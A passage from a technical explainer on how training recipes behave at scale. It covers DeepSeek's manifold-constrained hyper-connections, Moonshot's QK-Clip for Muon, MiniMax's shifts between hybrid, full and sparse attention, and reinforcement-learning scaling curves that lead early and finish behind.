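| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
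| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Average | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

Unrepaired hyper-connections produced about four fifths of the repaired version's average gain. The small-scale benefit therefore carried over to 27 billion parameters, but the risk of instability grew. The run may have survived because each part of the model normalizes its input, so an oversized stream does not directly produce an oversized output. A deeper model or a longer run might not have recovered. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's later technical report, reports frequent numerical instability when hyper-connections extend over many layers.

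Factors other than size also matter, however. In the Tencent audit, hyper-connections did badly at 1.2 billion parameters and diverged at 3 billion, far below the size at which DeepSeek completed its run.

### Mixing without amplification

The fix, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every mixing matrix B to be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column sums to 1. In the two-stream example, dividing the matrix by 1.1 meets this requirement. Its rows become (0.91, 0.09) and (0.09, 0.91), and two streams that start at 1 stay at 1 after any number of steps.

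Because the rows sum to 1, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones. The columns also sum to 1, so mixing preserves the total across streams. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both properties still hold as layers are added.

To obtain such a matrix, the model starts with an unrestricted matrix and exponentiates each entry to make it positive. It then rescales each column to sum to 1, then each row, and repeats this 20 times. Rescaling the rows slightly changes the column sums, so the result is only approximately doubly stochastic. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the worst amplification was about 1.6, compared with nearly 3,000 before the repair. Wang and Qiu (2026) warn in *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* that 20 rounds may be too few for some matrices, which would leave the amplification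 uncontrolled, and they offer a faster and more accurate way to calculate the matrix.

The repaired model trained smoothly and finished with a loss 0.021 below the baseline's. DeepSeek reported 6.7% extra training time after optimizing its code. mHC's advantage over the baseline shrank only slightly from 3 to 27 billion parameters.

DeepSeek then used mHC in two released models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model had ordinary residual connections. V4-Pro has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. It trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to about 10^25 operations, or 1,500 times the compute of the 27-billion-parameter run. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Both models use four streams and 20 rounds of rescaling, the same settings as the small experiments.

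DeepSeek's V4 models show that training with mHC can work at the lower edge of frontier scale, but not how much mHC helps there. DeepSeek compared them with its earlier V3.2 model, but V4 also has new attention layers, a new optimizer and new data.

### Attention scores that kept growing under Muon

Muon trained small models faster than AdamW, which made it attractive to Moonshot AI because the company wanted to get more out of a limited supply of good text. When the company scaled Muon up for its Kimi K2 model, some attention scores became extremely large. This happened more often with Muon than with AdamW, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report.

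If one token's score is 10 higher than the only alternative, softmax gives it 99.995% of the weight. The derivative of a weight p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the two tokens share the weight equally but only 0.00005 here. Once the gaps between scores become this large, training can hardly correct an attention head's focus on a single token.

The Moonshot team used plain Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, and the largest attention score quickly passed 1,000. The team says that scores this large usually lead to loss spikes and occasionally to divergence, but does not report that this run diverged.

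The team's explanation for Muon's role is a hypothesis. Normalization limits the size of the vectors entering attention, so very large attention scores must come from the weight matrices that produce queries and keys. Muon, unlike Adam, makes updates of about equal size in all directions, so more of its updates may align with directions in which the matrix is already strong and strengthen them further. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so if both matrices double in strength, the scores can quadruple.

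### The clipping rule

Two standard remedies for growing attention scores did not suit Kimi K2. Capping the scores still lets the underlying queries and keys keep growing. QK-Norm normalizes the queries and keys, so it needs the full keys, but K2 uses a memory-saving form of attention that never computes them in full when generating text.

Moonshot instead shrinks the weights. After each Muon update, its QK-Clip rule checks the largest score S that each attention head produced in that step. If S exceeds a threshold τ, the rule calculates

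γ = τ/S

and multiplies the head's query and key weights by √γ each. (One component of the keys is shared by all heads, so the rule leaves it alone and scales the matching query weights by the full γ.) With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 400, γ is 0.25. Both sets of weights shrink by half, which brings the score back to 100. Heads below the threshold are unaffected.

K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. The largest attention score climbed quickly to the threshold of 100 and stayed there for about the first 30% of training, then declined without any change to the clipping rule. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads needed clipping at least once. After that, every head's scores fell below 100 and clipping stopped. The loss curve had no spikes.

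There is no matching run of K2 without the rule, so nobody knows whether the model would have diverged. The claim that clipping does no harm also depends on a small experiment, in which even a threshold of 30 barely changed the loss of a model with 3 billion parameters, 0.5 billion of them active. Clipping may well have had little effect on K2's loss too, since most heads never triggered the rule.

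Later models differ in whether they need QK-Clip. *Motif 3* (2026) adopted it to control the growth of attention logits under Muon. DeepSeek also trained V4 with Muon but did not use QK-Clip, because V4's attention design allows the queries and keys to be normalized directly.

A high attention score can be harmless. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released model that works normally. The scores come from heads that routinely attend to one token, and they did not grow during fine-tuning with either Muon or AdamW. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so watching for growth makes more sense than treating 100 or 1,000 as a universal danger level.

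### Raising the learning rate in small models

Growing attention scores were a known problem before Muon. Dehghani and colleagues had seen them in an image model with 22 billion parameters and had introduced QK-Norm to fix the problem. Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such failures occur only in large models. They used AdamW to train Transformers with a few million parameters or more, at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3.

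At high learning rates, the attention scores also exploded in small models. Without QK-Norm, larger models failed at lower learning rates, so a developer who keeps the rate fixed while enlarging the model will eventually cross the limit, and the failure will look like an effect of size. With QK-Norm, even a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3.

The team reproduced a second failure, first reported in Google's large PaLM model, in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. The model's final layer gives each possible next token a score y, and softmax computes the token's probability by dividing e^y by the sum Z = Σe^y. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss doesn't constrain the scores' overall level. At a learning rate of 0.1 and without weight decay, the scores drifted to very negative values late in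 training and the loss diverged. PaLM's remedy, a small penalty of 0.0001 × (ln Z)², also worked in the small model.

Wortsman and colleagues also used small models to predict a failure in a larger one. They recorded the largest attention score after 2,000 steps in models of several sizes, and every run with a score above 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the smaller models and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed this threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged, with a score close to the predicted one.

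Tracking internal quantities also revealed a problem that a small model's loss would not have shown. The small number ε in Adam's denominator, √v + ε, is normally 10^(−8). Gradients shrank as models grew, and in the largest models √v approached ε. When the two are equal, the update is half as large as it would be without ε. Lowering ε to 10^(−15) improved a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3.

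### Failures that are cheap to provoke, and failures that are not

A small model can reproduce a large model's failure if researchers know which quantity grows and have a setting that increases it. For attention scores, the learning rate and low-precision arithmetic are two such settings. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) describes training runs that collapsed because of rounding errors in attention, and compares remedies each applied at the same point in training. Clipping the queries and keys rescued both runs, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. Changing how softmax handles its largest score rescued neither, with final losses of 6.45 and 8.07.

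Tests on small models can also show that a fix is incomplete. In *Musec* (2026), both plain Muon and Muon with QK-Clip, which limits attention scores, diverged in a small GPT-style model at a learning rate of 0.5. Limiting the singular values of Muon's momentum kept training stable, so large attention scores can't be the only cause of Muon's instability.

For hyper-connections, the obvious setting to match in a small test is depth. DeepSeek's 3-billion-parameter model had only 12 layers, so it mixed its streams 24 times, while the large one mixed them 60 times. A narrow model with 30 layers would match the large model's depth with a small fraction of the compute, and multiplying its mixing matrices together takes almost no computation. Its matrices might not drift as far from a gain of 1, but the test would at least include the 60 multiplications that cause the problem. Wortsman and colleagues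 found that, in ordinary Transformers, adding layers increased training's sensitivity to the learning rate faster than adding width did.

Such stress tests are better at revealing weak points than at predicting whether a particular large run will fail. The 4.8-billion-parameter model diverged at a learning rate 25 times the peak rate in DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter runs. The method was also designed for slow divergence, and Wortsman and colleagues did not try to reproduce sudden loss spikes. Some failures also give no early warning, as with HybridNorm, whose gradients looked normal until just before it diverged.

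Failures that nobody has explained are the hardest to provoke. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4's training had repeated loss spikes even though the model used both mHC and normalized attention. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. The team traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the router, which chooses the experts for each token, seemed to make those values worse.

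Two measures controlled the spikes. One limits the values inside the experts' feed-forward layers to a fixed range. The other uses a slightly older copy of the network's parameters to choose experts, which breaks the feedback between the router and the rest of the model. This second measure adds about 20% to training time while active, so DeepSeek's software turns it on only after a spike and later turns it off. The team says it does not fully understand why either measure works, so a researcher with a small model would have to guess which setting to raise.

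## MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax replaced most of the full attention in its Text-01 model with a kind that needs less computation. Small models with this mixed design had done as well as full-attention models on standard benchmarks. MiniMax reported that larger ones trained smoothly but turned out to be worse at multi-step reasoning, which nobody had measured earlier. In October 2025 it went back to full attention for its M2 model. The company's published figures are weak evidence that model size caused the problem. They show more clearly that the result depends on text length and the choice of benchmark.

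### What each kind of attention costs

In full attention, the model compares each new token's query with the key of every earlier token and then averages their values. For one head with vectors of d numbers and t tokens so far, this takes about 4td operations. The computation per token grows with the length of the text, so the total computation grows with the square of the length. The model must also keep every earlier key and value in memory.

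In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the last w tokens, so the compute per token stops growing at 4wd. Older information can still reach a token, but only through successive layers, each of which moves it forward by at most w tokens.

Linear attention removes the softmax. The model can then add up the products of keys and values as it reads, and never needs to go back to the individual tokens:

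S ← S + kvᵀ

o = Sᵀq

S is a d × d matrix that stays the same size however long the text is. Updating and reading it takes about 4d² operations. The table gives the operations per head for one new token, with d = 128 and a window of 1,024 tokens.

| Tokens so far | Full | Sliding window | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 0.07 million |
| 32,768 | 17 million | 0.5 million | 0.07 million |
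| 131,072 | 67 million | 0.5 million | 0.07 million |
| 1,048,576 | 537 million | 0.5 million | 0.07 million |

This saving makes linear attention's recall less exact. Reading S with a query q returns Σ(q·kᵢ)vᵢ, a sum over all earlier tokens. If q matches one key and is perpendicular to all the others, the sum contains only that key's value. But at most 128 keys can be mutually perpendicular in 128 dimensions, so in a text of many thousands of tokens, other values get mixed into the result. Full attention keeps every token separate and can pick out one of them at any distance.

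### Small hybrids that matched full attention

In January 2025, MiniMax released Text-01, a model with 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active for each token. Seven of every eight layers use Lightning Attention, a fast implementation of linear attention, and the eighth uses full attention. As a result, only 10 of the 80 layers can look up any earlier token exactly.

The technical report, *MiniMax-01* (2025), describes the small experiments behind this choice. The team trained models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens and fitted a curve to each design:

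Full attention: L = 3.71 C^(−0.0798)

Hybrid: L = 3.48 C^(−0.0763)

Judging by the report's other formulas, C is in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 operations. At one petaflop-day the hybrid's loss is 6% lower. Its lead shrinks slowly with compute, and the curves would cross at about 7 × 10^27 operations, beyond any frontier run described so far. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, especially since the team used the same learning rate at every size. Still, the loss showed no sign of a problem with the hybrid.

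Pure linear attention had already shown a serious weakness that did not appear in its loss. Models with only Lightning layers also had a lower fitted loss than full attention, yet they did badly at finding a sentence planted in a long text, the "needle in a haystack" test. Sigmoid attention in the Tencent audit showed a similar mismatch between loss and benchmarks. Restoring full attention in every eighth layer fixed the problem, and the hybrids beat full attention at retrieval. The team attributed this advantage to S holding more numbers than the single output vector of softmax attention. That comparison leaves out softmax attention's stored keys and values, which make exact lookup possible.

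The largest published comparison used mixture-of-experts models with 28 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, trained on a trillion tokens. Training each model took about 3 × 10^22 operations. The hybrid led on six of eight benchmarks, including BBH (32.2 against 28.2) and MATH (6.8 against 4.6), and was slightly behind on school mathematics (18.5 against 18.8). At these scores neither model can carry out much multi-step reasoning, so a weakness in the hybrid's reasoning would have been hard to detect.

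### Deficits in multi-hop reasoning

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gave the company's account of what happened next in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, a version of which MiniMax (2025) published on 30 October. While the company was developing Text-01, developers commonly judged models by MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench, and the hybrid looked as good as full attention on those benchmarks. At a larger scale, the hybrid had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks".

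A multi-hop task requires several lookups, each of which depends on the one before. To trace a bug, for example, a model may have to find where a program sets a value, then which function calls that code, then what input the function received. Small errors compound along the chain. If one design gets 99% of single lookups right and another gets 95%, they differ by 4 points on a test with one lookup, but their success rates on chains of five lookups are 95% and 77%.

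Model size can also hide the gap. If small models are too weak to complete a five-step chain, both designs score near zero, and the difference appears only when the full-attention model is good enough to succeed. In either case, the weakness was there from the start, and a larger model or a harder test made it visible. MiniMax has not said whether this explains its result or whether the hybrids actually fell behind as they grew.

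MiniMax kept the hybrid design for its next model, described in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), but dropped it for M2. According to the technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), M2 uses full attention in all 62 layers. It has 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active. MiniMax trained it on 29.2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations.

MiniMax had other reasons for the change besides quality. Sun writes that linear attention should in theory need less compute than full attention once the context reaches a few thousand tokens, but that much of the existing code spends its time moving data instead of calculating. The running state S is sensitive to rounding, and M1 had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. Linear attention also lacked mature support for prefix caching, which reuses earlier work when prompts begin the same way, and for speculative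 decoding, which drafts several tokens at once and then checks them.

### Why a repaired test can fail again

After MiniMax learned of the multi-hop problem, it developed proxy metrics, which are tests that need less compute and are meant to predict performance on the real tasks. The team then adjusted the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on these metrics. Sun doubts that this result is conclusive, because nobody had checked whether the metrics still tracked real performance at larger scales. The M2 report also calls the correlation between the metrics and real performance fragile.

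That doubt is reasonable, because a team builds such a metric around a weakness it has already seen, at the sizes it has already trained. It then keeps the versions of the model that score well, some of which will have improved on the metric but not much on the tasks it stands for. Sun calls this an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise for it. A larger model may also take on tasks that depend on an ability the metric wasn't designed to cover.

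Checking the metrics also takes more compute on harder tasks. A team needs about 5,000 questions per model to separate success rates of 50% and 52% by two standard errors. Running that many is practical for multiple-choice questions but not for agent tasks that each take hundreds of steps. Sun also warns that a result from last month's data mix could reverse on today's.

### Sliding windows at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens

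The M2 report, published in May 2026, gives figures for another alternative, sliding-window attention. The team replaced some of the full attention in models at M2's scale with sliding windows and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. They varied the share of windowed attention, how they mixed it with full attention, and how the models encoded positions.

| Test after pretraining | Full attention | With sliding windows |
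|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER word extraction, 32K tokens | 99 | 99 |
| RULER word extraction, 128K tokens | 90 | 72 |
| RULER multiple lookups, 32K tokens | 99 | 99 |
| RULER multiple lookups, 128K tokens | 99 | 93 |
| MTOB, translation into English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| MTOB, translation from English | 44.8 | 27.2 |

In the word-extraction test, the model must find the most frequent words in a long list, which requires combining information from the whole text. The designs tie at 32,000 tokens, but the windowed model is 18 points behind at 128,000. In MTOB, the model must translate a language with very few speakers using reference material in the prompt. A developer who looked only at MMLU, MATH and the shorter RULER tests would have concluded that the windows did not hurt performance.

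After fine-tuning, full attention led on seven of twelve benchmarks, sliding windows led on four, and the two tied on one. Full attention was ahead on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified (54.7 against 50.2) and on the telecom part of τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents (32.5 against 21.0), but sliding windows were ahead on its retail part (67.5 against 62.3). The averages across all twelve were only 1.1 points apart (52.1 and 51.0), so a single overall score would have hidden most of these differences. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as the 1.9 points on GAIA, which come from two answers out of 103.

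MiniMax says the windowed models did significantly worse on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens, but its table does not sort the benchmarks by length. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka also considers the comparison more nuanced than a simple win for full attention.

The experiment converted existing models to use windows, which may be harder than training with windows from the start. Sun reports that heads that search the whole text form early in pretraining and change little in later training. The team could keep full attention for the heads it identified, but it could not find them all.

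### What the case says about scale

MiniMax published a small-scale comparison of linear and full attention but not a large-scale one. It has not said how big the hybrids with the multi-hop deficit were, which tests they failed or by how much, and it has not released a full-attention version of Text-01. M2 has about half the total parameters of Text-01 and about a fifth of the active ones, so it is not a scaled-up version. Running the same multi-hop tests on both designs at several sizes would show whether the deficit depends on size.

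The sliding-window comparison holds model size fixed, so it cannot show an effect of size. The Text-01 experiments suggest that this weakness also appears in small models when they are given the right test. At 1 and 3 billion parameters, hybrids that used sliding windows in place of Lightning Attention scored between 26 and 58% on the needle test, while the Lightning hybrids scored 96 and 98%. On common-sense questions, the two designs were less than 2 points apart.

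Finding the right test is hard, though. The Lightning hybrids scored almost perfectly on the needle-in-a-haystack test, but according to MiniMax they were still weaker at multi-hop reasoning.

### Hybrids at other laboratories

Other companies have continued to build hybrids, at sizes well above M2's. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 publicly documented releases. Hybrids were none of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026 up to September. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion, both use three linear-attention layers for every layer that can look up individual tokens. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro uses sliding windows in 60 of its 70 layers.

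Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 differ from Text-01 in two ways. They have full attention in one layer out of four instead of one out of eight, and their linear layers use a better update called the delta rule:

S ← S + βk(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

The layer reads what S already returns for the key k, then writes only the difference between that and the new value v, scaled by β. This reduces the overlap between stored values. MiniMax's result, which came from linear attention that uses simple addition, may therefore not apply to newer linear attention.

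The releases show that hybrids can be good enough for leading open models, but not that a hybrid equals a full-attention model of the same size. The survey compares finished products that also differ in data, size and training, and Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, warn against drawing causal conclusions from it. Some developers still prefer full attention. For example, K2-Horizon, a 375-billion-parameter model from 2026, uses it throughout.

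### MiniMax's move to sparse attention

MiniMax left full attention again in June 2026. Its M3 model, which has about 428 billion parameters according to the MiniMax model card, uses sparse attention in 57 of 60 layers. Sparse attention keeps every key and value in memory, as full attention does, but each query uses only some of them. In M3's version, a small separate network scores blocks of 128 tokens, and the model attends to 16 blocks, or 2,048 tokens. Unlike a sliding window, the selection can include any part of the text.

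Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, give the cost for a text of N tokens as

Full: 2H·d·N²

Sparse: G·d·N² + 4H·d·N·2048,

where H is the number of query heads and G the number of key-value heads, and the scoring network also uses vectors of width d. The sparse cost still contains N², because the network scores every earlier token, but with 64 query heads and 4 key-value heads that term is 32 times smaller than the full cost. The saving comes to about 2-fold at 8,000 tokens, 16-fold at 128,000 and 28-fold at a million.

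The comparison used models with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion active, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. The model trained with sparse attention from the start scored 67.2 on MMLU and 77.5 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, against 67.0 and 75.0 for full attention. A second model switched to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. After further training on long texts, it scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention, and lost only 1.4 points on the word-counting part.

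This success makes it less likely that conversion alone caused the sliding windows to fail, although the models and training differed. In a pilot with 10.5-billion-parameter models, those using sliding windows also predicted the text of agent tasks less well than those using sparse attention with the same token budget. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains in long-text retrieval.

In the small pilot models, the scoring network worked best when it also contributed to the layer's output. When the team moved to the larger model and began training with a short phase of full attention, this contribution made no consistent difference, and they removed it from the final recipe. They attribute the different result to the new starting phase rather than to the model's larger size.

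The engineering objections have weakened too. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, has supported prefix caching and speculative decoding for M3 since M3's release. MiniMax reports that, with a context of a million tokens, M3 needs a twentieth of the previous generation's compute per token.

In December 2026 the company extended the approach to M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters and, according to MiniMax, a new version of sparse attention in all 68 layers. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that the design reduces M4's need for fast memory and lets it run on several kinds of chip, including Huawei's. The 109-billion-parameter models are a quarter the size of M3 and one twenty-fifth the size of M4. MiniMax is therefore relying on a smaller-scale comparison again, but this time the comparison included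 long texts.

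## Reinforcement-learning recipes that lead early and finish behind

After pretraining, developers train language models further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Scale here means the length of this training as well as the size of the model. A recipe can lead for thousands of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and then level off at a score that a slower recipe later passes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments on this, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek spent on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, though on newer chips.

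### Learning from checked answers

The team trained on mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. At each step, the model writes 16 solutions to each of 48 problems, and the program marks them right or wrong. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions to a problem are right, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward gives each right solution an "advantage" of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

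Writing solutions takes most of the computation. To save time, some chips write solutions while others update the model, so the writers work with a slightly outdated copy. The update corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio

ρ = p_new / p_old,

where p_new is the token's probability under the current model and p_old its probability under the copy that wrote it. Very large ratios would cause very large updates, so every recipe limits them. GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, and its variant DAPO ignore a token once its ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. CISPO, which MiniMax used for its M1 model, caps the ratio but keeps learning from every token.

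### Ceiling and speed

Every 100 steps, Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate, the share of solutions that are right, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the recipe would approach with unlimited training. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Together, Cmid and B describe the recipe's speed.

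Suppose two hypothetical recipes both start at 0.20 and have B = 2. The fast one has a ceiling of 0.50 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 0.65 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.350 | 0.226 |
| 2,000 | 0.440 | 0.290 |
| 4,000 | 0.482 | 0.425 |
| 8,000 | 0.495 | 0.560 |
| 16,000 | 0.499 | 0.624 |

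With C in thousands of GPU-hours, the curves cross where

0.30/(1 + 1/C²) = 0.45/(1 + 16/C²).

This gives C² = 29, or about 5,400 GPU-hours. A team that stopped at 2,000 GPU-hours would see the fast recipe 15 points ahead. Soon after the crossover, the slow recipe passes 0.50, which the fast one never reaches. This difference cannot be stated as a speedup, because no amount of compute would let the fast recipe catch up.

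### Small batches and short solutions

Khatri and colleagues combined existing methods, including CISPO, into a recipe they call ScaleRL. They compared it with their own versions of four published recipes: DAPO, DeepSeek's GRPO, Mistral's recipe for its Magistral model, and MiniMax's recipe. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, 0.61. The team warns that methods that look better on a small compute budget can be worse on a large one. The DeepSeek recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more of its solutions hit the length limit before reaching an answer. ScaleRL and the MiniMax recipe stayed close to their predicted curves when the team trained them for longer.

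The clearest examples of early leads come from two of ScaleRL's own settings, batch size and maximum solution length. The table lists the fitted constants.

| Version of ScaleRL | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (768 solutions per batch, up to 14,000 tokens each) | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 2,048 solutions per batch | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per solution | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
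| Standard, on the larger Llama 4 Scout model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

According to these constants, the standard version has made about 70% of its total gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, while the versions with larger batches or longer solutions have made only 12 to 15% of theirs. If all three start from the same pass rate, between 0.2 and 0.4, the slower versions overtake it between about 28,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours. The team's first comparisons of design choices ran for only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours.

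Increasing model size also raised the performance ceiling. Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result using one-sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

### Changes that raised the ceiling

The team first changed one part of a simple baseline at a time. Replacing DAPO's rule for limiting ratios with CISPO raised the ceiling substantially, as did replacing it with GSPO, which computes one ratio for a whole solution. The chips that generate solutions and those that update the model run different software, and small rounding differences between them distort the ratios. Computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers reduced this error and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

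Other choices mainly changed the speed of training. How advantages were normalized made little difference to the result. PipelineRL, which lets the chips that generate text run continuously and receive each new version of the model immediately, reached a similar performance ceiling much sooner than a setup that alternates between generating and updating. Part of that gain comes from chips spending less time idle, so it reduces GPU-hours without necessarily reducing the number of operations.

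The team then started from the complete ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Almost every version had about the same ceiling, within the 0.02 margin of error that the team estimated from three repeated runs. Going back to DAPO's rule lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely moved the ceiling. Going back to lower precision also made little difference, but on Scout the 32-bit calculation helped again. A change can therefore raise the ceiling of a weak recipe and affect only the speed of a strong one, so testing it on one baseline is not enough to determine which kind of change it is.

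GSPO had a different problem with scale. Some of its runs diverged on both the 8-billion-parameter model and Scout. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this on the 8-billion-parameter model but not on Scout.

### How much of a run is enough

In the 16,000-hour experiments, the curves fitted to the first 8,000 hours closely matched the rest of training. For the 100,000-hour run, which used the larger batch, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, close to where the run levelled off. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem.

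But most of the improvement had already happened by the halfway point. According to the fitted constants, the long run had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. If the starting pass rate was between 0.2 and 0.4, the second half would have added only one or two percentage points, about the margin of error. The run is good evidence that ScaleRL stays stable and levels off where expected, but weaker evidence that researchers can forecast a large improvement before it happens.

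Estimating the ceiling earlier is harder because curves with different ceilings can look alike before they flatten. At the midpoint, the pass rate rises by B(A − R0)/4 for each unit of ln C. A recipe with B = 2 and a total gain of 0.30 has the same midpoint slope as one with B = 1.33 and a total gain of 0.45. Measurements from the steep part of the curve therefore give a better estimate of the product of B and the total gain than of the ceiling.

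Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reached the same conclusion and gave up on estimating the ceiling because most of their runs had not flattened. They instead fitted a straight line in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. They trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the loss after pretraining predicted the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

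*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of public training runs, suggests that the first 20% of a run is usually too little to predict the rest. It scored forecasts made from that first 20%, where 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 means a perfect forecast. The best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.62 on the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning but only 0.13 on reinforcement-learning rewards. The best language model, which was also given the run's settings and code, scored 0.43 on rewards. No method reliably identified runs that were going to fail.

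Stopping weak runs early can therefore discard recipes that start slowly but would finish ahead. *LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that tunes reinforcement learning. The system stopped 62.1% of its runs early, after comparing each with the best completed run. ScaleRL with large batches would look poor in such a comparison for a long time.

### Curves with and without a ceiling

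In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the S-shaped curve against the straight line in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Both fitted the first 200 steps well and were often almost indistinguishable there, so the team could not have told from the quality of the fit which to trust. After step 200, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code flattened as the S-shaped curve predicted.

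Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found another law without a ceiling below 100%. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the share of wrong answers, L, falls as a power of compute:

log L = −k log C + E.

The exponent k grows with model size, but by less and less. Constants fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted how quickly the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The smaller models' results carried over well here, although the larger model was only a little more than twice the size of the 32-billion-parameter one. For the same compute, the 32-billion-parameter model led at first because it could take more training steps, but the larger model later overtook it.

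The power law does not rule out ceilings. Khatri and colleagues also found that a power law could fit part of a run well and still give the wrong endpoint, so the two results may differ because Tan's runs ended before they flattened.

All these laws cover a narrow range of tasks. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to held-out problems from the same collection as the training data, and tried code only in a joint run with mathematics. However, runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning. In the study by Tan, Geng and colleagues, training on mathematics brought little benefit in code or science and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Khatri and colleagues left multi-turn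 tasks, such as those AI agents perform, to future work.

### Disagreements between recipes

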